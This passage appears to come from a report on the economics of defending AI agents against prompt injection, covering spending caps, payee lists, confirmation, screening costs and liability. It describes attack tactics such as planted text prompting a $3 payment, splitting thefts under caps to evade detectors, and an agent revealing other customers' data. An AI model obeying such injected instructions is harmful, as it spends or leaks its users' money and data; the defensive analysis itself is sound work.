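**Narrow permissions.** The simplest limit is to give an agent only the tools its task needs. An agent that summarises the news doesn't need a credit card, and a thief can't get money from an agent that can't pay. Yet people may leave such limits off, as they did with the OpenClaw sandbox that stopped the laboratory worm, either because they want their agents to reach everything or because they never look at the setting.

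**Spending caps.** *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes a virtual card that Mastercard introduced in September 2026 for people to give to an agent. The cardholder can limit the amount, restrict the card to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. A cap is reliable because software can enforce it without judging whether a purchase is honest. But it doesn't stop small payments such as the $3 licence payment, which even a $20 cap would let through.

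Attackers can also divide a large theft into small ones. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested detectors on simulated payment records based on real ones. The detectors flagged 90% of sessions in which an agent exceeded its limit, but only 53% of those in which it split the spending to stay under the limit. There were about 30 sessions of each kind, so either figure could be off by up to 19 percentage points. A cap on total daily spending limits this tactic more than a cap on each payment does.

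**Approved destinations.** An agent can be restricted to paying accounts on a fixed list or emailing certain addresses. This helps because detectors seem bad at noticing the wrong recipient. Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged only 6% of sessions in which someone had changed the payee, about the same as their false-alarm rate. A list doesn't help when the real payee is dishonest. The detectors caught only 3% of sessions in which a real seller charged more than its quoted price, because honest prices vary too. A list also prevents the agent from buying from a cheaper shop it finds elsewhere, and finding cheaper shops may be why the user wanted an agent.

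Asking shoppers to confirm purchases burdens them little at present because most want to be asked. Sataua reports a survey by the payments company ACI Worldwide in which only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant make purchases that met their preset conditions without further approval. Muse presents each purchase to the user for final approval.

Confirmation protects users less when the request looks sensible. A programmer whose agent says it needs a $3 licence to fix an error may well click yes. And in the shoe experiment, the planted text had already changed the choices the user would see.

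Human review also makes no sense for very small payments. The median of the payments behind Srivastava and Paul's benchmark was $0.007, and one human review costs about $1, or 143 times as much. Their detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. If each session contained one payment, reviewing the false alarms would cost an average of 6.5 cents per payment, which is more than nine times the median payment but a negligible part of a $200 purchase (calculated here).

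**Delay and reversal.** Cardholders can often dispute a payment months later, whereas the x402 payments that Srivastava and Paul studied are final. An attacker who offers both methods will hope the agent uses x402. The operator can withhold irreversible payment methods from the agent or give it a wallet holding only a few dollars. A one-day delay would spoil the purchase of concert tickets, and a seller who delivers immediately bears the loss if the buyer cancels.

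Reversal also depends on who is liable. Mastercard told Sataua that the usual card protections would apply to purchases by agents, but did not say who would be responsible when an agent bought something outside its instructions.

The operator can separate the model that reads outside text from the tools that could do damage. In an agent that pays invoices, for example, one model reads each invoice and can only fill in a form with the supplier, the order number and the amount. If the form matches an open order, an ordinary program pays the account already on file. An injection in the invoice can make the model fill in a false amount, but it can't add a new payee or send an email. Debi and colleagues recommend checks of this kind outside the model, though they didn't test them.

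This makes the system less flexible, because a supplier who really has changed banks must wait for a person to update the file. Keeping what an agent reads from determining what it does is even harder with a coding agent, which reads installation instructions in order to follow them.

### A $20 cap and a day to cancel

Suppose the attacker in the reference case would keep the whole $50 if there were no spending cap or cancellation period. Now suppose the agent can spend no more than $20 a day in total, and payments to a new recipient wait one day, during which the owner receives a notice and can cancel. If 80% of owners cancel, the attacker collects $20 one time in five, or $4 on average.

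| Limits | Expected payoff | Revenue per exposure | Exposures needed to recover $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 5 cents | 20,400 |
| $20 cap | $20 | 2 cents | 52,600 |
| Cap, and half of owners cancel | $10 | 1 cent | 111,000 |
| Cap, and 80% cancel | $4 | 0.4 cents | 333,000 |
| Cap, and 95% cancel | $1 | 0.1 cents | no number is enough |

All of these figures are this report's own calculations, based on the same 0.1% success rate and cost of a tenth of a cent per exposure. The 80% is a guess, and it matters more than the cap. At today's estimated 100 exposures a day, an attacker would need about nine years, instead of seven months, to recover the $1,000 spent on finding an attack.

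The attacker can respond by requesting smaller payments. If only 10% of owners would bother to cancel a $3 payment, that request would bring in an average of $2.70, nearly as much as the $20 one. So even if 95% of owners cancelled the $20 payments, reducing their average payoff to $1, the attacker could still get $2.70 by requesting $3. At $2.70, the attacker still makes a profit unless fewer than one in 2,700 exposures succeeds (calculated here). Preventing this requires someone to review small payments in bulk, as a vendor could.

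A $20 cap would also block the average Muse purchase, which is over $200. A more usable version would let the agent spend up to $20 a day freely and have it ask its owner about anything above that.

### Attacks that need no payment

Besides money, an agent can give away much that an attacker may want, such as customer records, a password or the contents of an inbox. A spending cap doesn't protect any of these. This is a serious objection to relying on payment controls, especially for companies, whose agents often have access to valuable files but no payment tool.

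Several of the other limits still work if they cover information as well as money. Suppose a customer-service agent can read a list of 10,000 customers, which a criminal would buy for $50. If the software lets the agent open only 20 records per task, a successful attack yields data worth 10 cents at the same price per record, well below the $1 the attacker needs. However, the company can no longer ask that agent questions about its customers as a whole.

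The software must enforce such a limit itself. In a second experiment, Debi and colleagues typed instructions into their shopping agent to make it reveal other customers' details, and it did so in two of ten trials. The agent accepted a claim about the user's identity without checking it again. This was a direct injection, but the same fault would matter for planted text. If the database had returned only the logged-in customer's records, the agent would have had no others to reveal.

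A list of approved recipients can stop an agent from emailing stolen files to a stranger, but the agent must also be blocked from sending data by opening a web address that contains it. Delay helps less, because nobody can recall a leaked document. Stolen credentials can be made to expire, however. If an agent's access key works for only one service and expires after an hour, a thief who needs a day to find a buyer will be too late to sell it. Card networks and exchanges have less influence over the sale of stolen data, since the buyer pays the thief privately, and a spy may not need a buyer.

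A saboteur may be after satisfaction or a rival's trouble rather than money, so no break-even rate applies. Narrow permissions and confirmation before deletion still reduce the damage, and delay becomes useful again if the system keeps deleted files for a month. A saboteur who demands a ransom needs to collect money, but Savage's exception suggests that blocking card payments won't prevent that. A company that can restore its files from a backup has much less reason to pay.

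## Comparing the levers and deciding who pays

We can compare the levers by their effect on the attacker's return, which is revenue divided by cost. In the reference case the return is 50. The table below shows how various changes affect the profit of that attacker and of a spammer who made the same pharmacy sales as Storm, rented Cutwail at $3.33 per million emails and earned a 50% commission. The spammer's return is only 1.18.

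| Change | Reference case, profit per 1,000 exposures | Storm, profit per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49.00 | $0.60 |
| Cost up 10% | $48.90 | $0.27 |
| Cost doubled | $48.00 | −$2.73 |
| Cost up tenfold | $40.00 | −$29.37 |
| Success rate or payoff down 10% | $44.00 | $0.21 |
| Success rate or payoff halved | $24.00 | −$1.37 |
| Success rate or payoff cut tenfold | $4.00 | −$2.94 |
| Both cut tenfold | −$0.50 | −$3.29 |

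These are this report's own calculations, and they leave out fixed costs. Doubling the cost takes only $1 from the injection attacker but puts the spammer out of business. If r is the return, an attack stops making money once defenders multiply its cost by r, divide its revenue by r, or combine smaller changes that multiply to r. For small changes,

1% more cost removes 1/(r − 1)% of the profit

1% less revenue removes r/(r − 1)% of the profit

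For Storm, these are 5.6% and 6.6%, so a defender could have chosen whichever lever was cheapest. In the reference case, they are 0.02% and 1.02%. When the return is that high, defenders should start with the success rate and the payoff.

That order also benefits victims. Raising attackers' costs helps victims only if the attackers give up, whereas lowering the success rate reduces thefts even if the attacks continue. Cutting the payoff helps victims only if the money stays in their accounts or is returned. If an exchange freezes stolen coins, the thief can't spend them, but the victim still doesn't have the money until someone returns it.

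The estimates for particular defences fit on the same scale.

| Defence | Divides the return by | Return left, from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 43-second puzzle for each message | 1.5 | 33 |
| $20 daily spending cap | 2.5 | 20 |
| Model improvement as large as Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 2.75 | 18 |
| Blacklist that rejects 80% of attempts | 5 | 10 |
| Filter as good as Anthropic's improved safeguards | 5.7 | 9 |
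| $20 cap, and 80% of owners cancel within a day | 12.5 | 4 |

If the defences fail independently, their factors multiply, and any combination with a product above 50 makes the attack lose money. The last two together divide the return by about 71 (calculated here). Storm's spammer would have lost money if the return had been divided by just 1.2.

### What screening costs

Defenders also have to consider their own costs. Rao and Reiley report that Yahoo Mail spent about $55 million a year fighting spam for 500 million accounts, or 11 cents per account. Filtering was cheap partly because blacklists had already rejected most of the mail.

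Screening everything with a language model costs more. If an average email or web page is 2,000 tokens long and a small screening model costs 10 cents per million tokens, screening one item costs 0.02 cents. For an agent that reads 50 items a day, that is $3.65 a year, 33 times what Yahoo spent on an account. With Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million tokens, it would be $292 a year (all calculated here; the small model's price is an assumption).

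False alarms can cost more than the screening. The table assumes that a filter wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless items, the rate for the best web detectors described earlier, and that a person can check each flagged item for $1. For an agent that skips flagged items instead, it assumes that one skipped item in 20 would have been worth $5 to the user.

| Per million items that agents read unattended | Amount (calculated here) |
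|---|---|
| Running the small model | $200 |
| Running Fable 5.2 | $16,000 |
| People checking the false alarms | $2,500 |
| Usefulness lost by skipping flagged items | $625 |
| Losses to attackers today | $14 |
| Losses to attackers in the fast scenario for 2029 | $230 |

At today's estimated losses, adding this filter to every agent would cost far more than it saved. Even in the fast scenario, the losses would be barely as large as the cost of running the small model. This comparison applies only to an extra filter. Vendors already screen what their agents read, and losses might be much higher if they stopped.

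An extra filter could still make sense for the few agents that can do serious damage. If 1% of items account for all the losses from tailored attacks, those losses come to about $1,370 per million of those items. A filter that prevented 80% of the losses would save about $1,100, while running the small model and skipping flagged items would cost $825 (calculated here). Having people check the flagged items would cost too much even for these agents.

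### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar earned

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, less than the $50 billion others had often cited, and brought in about $200 million worldwide. That is a cost-to-revenue ratio of about 100 to 1. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans examines the estimate and writes that the ratio is far higher than for driving or stealing cars.

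Most of the cost was people's time. Rao and Reiley assumed that each spam email that gets past the filters takes five seconds to deal with, and valued that time at $25 an hour, for a total of $14 billion a year. Gans puts the number of such emails at 900,000 a day, but that many would cost only $11 million a year. A total of $14 billion would require about 1.1 billion a day (calculated here). Rao and Reiley added $6.5 billion for anti-spam technology, which Gans calls a "guesstimate".

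Gans asked other people how long they took, and their answers suggested one second.

| Time per spam email | Cost of time | Total with technology | Ratio to $200 million (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $14 billion | $20.5 billion | 103 to 1 |
| 1 second | $2.8 billion | $9.3 billion | 47 to 1 |
| None | $0 | $6.5 billion | 33 to 1 |

The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but spam clearly cost other people many times what it earned. Comparing American costs with worldwide revenue also makes the ratio too low. Other factors make it too high, since part of the $6.5 billion was profit for security companies and some recipients wanted the advertisements. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that there is real demand for spam, and the repeat orders in SpamIt's ledger support their argument.

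A high ratio doesn't show that defenders spent too much. Rao and Reiley estimated that without anti-spam technology people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. Gans replies that people would abandon email long before spam reached that level, and that the money spent on defence is better understood as the price of letting strangers write to you. The same applies to money spent defending agents that read strangers' messages.

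For now, the ratio of defense spending to attackers' revenue could be similar for prompt injection. Running the small model on everything that agents read unattended, and skipping what it flags, would cost about $30 million a year. The middle estimate of today's losses is $500,000, so even if attackers kept all of it, the ratio would be 60 to 1. The estimate for tailored attacks rests on a guess, and if those losses were ten times higher, the ratio would fall to 6 to 1 (both ratios calculated here).

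The costs would also differ in kind. Five seconds of a person's time costs 3.5 cents at Rao and Reiley's wage, about 170 times the small model's cost per item. But people spend those seconds only on the spam that reaches them, whereas a filter has to process every item. In the fast scenario for 2029, the same screening would cost less than four times what attackers took (calculated here), so a fall in the ratio of screening costs to attackers' takings could mean that attackers are taking more.

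### Why large providers have the advantage

Rao and Reiley report that the three largest webmail companies increased their combined market share from 55% to nearly 85% in six years. Spam helped them because filtering gets better and cheaper with size. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees a new campaign early, and one user's complaint can protect all the others. It also spends almost nothing per account on engineers' wages. Filtering can't explain the whole increase, since Gmail also attracted people by offering far more free storage than its rivals.

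The same economics apply to agents. A security team that costs $3 million a year works out to 3 cents per agent for a company with 100 million agents and $300 per agent for one with 10,000 (calculated here). The larger company also sees more attacks. A small operator will probably have to buy its screening from a large one or use a public detector, which attackers can test against.

Small operators are at less of a disadvantage when limiting what attackers can gain. A spending cap or a list of approved payees needs no attack data and works as well for ten agents as for ten million. A small company should put its own effort into permissions and buy its other defenses.

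Gans doubts that the companies that benefit from the problem want to end it. Security firms sell the defences, and a good spam filter gave the big webmail companies an advantage over smaller rivals, so neither would gain from a permanent solution. Agent vendors have a stronger reason to want one, because fear of hijacking limits what customers will let an agent do.

### Who bears the losses in late 2026

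Refunding a victim doesn't reduce the attacker's income, but liability still matters to the forecast because whoever has to pay for the losses has a reason to pay for defences.

In the United States, banks are trying to leave the losses with customers. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that by October the two banks and JPMorgan had restricted outside agents' access to accounts. Bank of America said its limits would stay while it worked out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises. The banks may have another motive, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

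In November, Citi told customers that they are responsible for what outside agents do on their behalf (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). Wells Fargo's similar terms took effect on 24 November. The warnings cover agents that are hacked as well as agents that make mistakes (Collins, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, 2026). Large banks are tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026). Regulators are now looking at whether banks are treating customers unfairly (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

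A bank's terms can't remove rights that federal law gives its customers, but it is unclear how that law applies to payments made by an agent after a prompt injection. Regulation E protects consumers from unauthorised electronic payments. CBA, the retail banks' trade group, argues that this protection may not apply to someone who gave an agent their payment details, just as it may not apply to someone who lent a friend their card. A lawyer quoted in *AI Agents Can Move Money* suggests that courts might instead treat a prompt injection like the theft of a customer's login details, which would put the customer in a much stronger position.

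American victims could also sue the company behind the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a plaintiff might argue that an agent was defective because it had too few safeguards or didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts seem likely to apply existing law to such cases. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI, which found that judges mostly relied on existing doctrines.

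English law offers victims less. In a statement on AI harms published in the summer of 2026, a group of lawyers called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that ordinary contract and tort law will govern most cases (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). If nobody was at fault, the victim usually bears the loss unless a contract provides otherwise. The taskforce also thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by others (Slaughter and May, *New statement on liability for AI harms*).

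*Agent Liability* notes that a revised Product Liability Directive applies in the European Union from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a victim has to prove only that the software was defective and caused the damage, not that its maker was careless. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss, so it probably won't help someone whose agent sent $50 to a thief. secureagentics argues in *Update 46 who is actually accountable* that a company using an agent that leaks personal data must report the breach, even if an injection caused it.

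### Who should bear them

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) borrows the legal economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties could reduce it, any party that bears none of the loss will spend too little on prevention. The paper adds that no country has yet deliberately decided how to divide liability for agents.

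Suppose that a company runs a million agents and that one in 1,000 loses $50 each year, for a total of $50,000. The company could halve the losses by spending $10,000 on better checks. Each user could halve their own risk by reviewing payments for five minutes a year, but that time is worth $2.08 at $25 an hour, and the review would save them an average of only 2.5 cents. If users bear the losses, they won't do the review, and the company has little direct reason to pay for the checks. If the company bears the losses, paying for the checks saves it a net $15,000.

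This is the main argument for making the agent's operator pay. The operator also chooses the agent's tools and limits, which determine most of the payoff. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar rule that makes the agent's provider responsible for actions outside what the user authorised. The drawback is that an operator with only 10,000 agents would save just $250 from the same $10,000 of checks. It would spend less by skipping the checks and paying its victims their $500 a year, but one $50,000 theft could bankrupt it.

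The model's developer can fix every copy at once, and usually has more money. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check for themselves (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a developer's design keeps users from seeing what an agent does, the users' failure to intervene shouldn't excuse the developer. Many unattended pipelines fit that description. However, a developer can't stop an operator from giving the model access to a company's bank account with no spending limit, and the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install a fix.

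Banks and other platforms can see payments from many customers and sometimes reverse them. Zeltser argues that liability has pushed banks to secure customers' devices four times, through measures such as recognising a customer's browser, and that agents will be next. But a bank can't see what an agent read before paying. A bank liable for every tricked agent would have good reason to block all agents, so it should probably be liable only for failures it could have prevented, such as ignoring reports about the thief's account.

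Users know best what they wanted and how much power they gave the agent. If they never bore any of the losses, some would switch off every safeguard. *Delegation Rights* would hold them responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings, which seems fairer than making them pay because an agent read a malicious page.

Juries may shift blame from the company deploying an AI system to the person using it, who usually has less money to compensate a victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found this shift in experiments with mock jurors and recommends joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any party at fault. That would protect victims when a small operator can't pay, but a rich developer found slightly at fault could have to pay for harm caused mostly by the operator's carelessness. Developers would then have a reason to require the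 companies that use their models to set spending limits.
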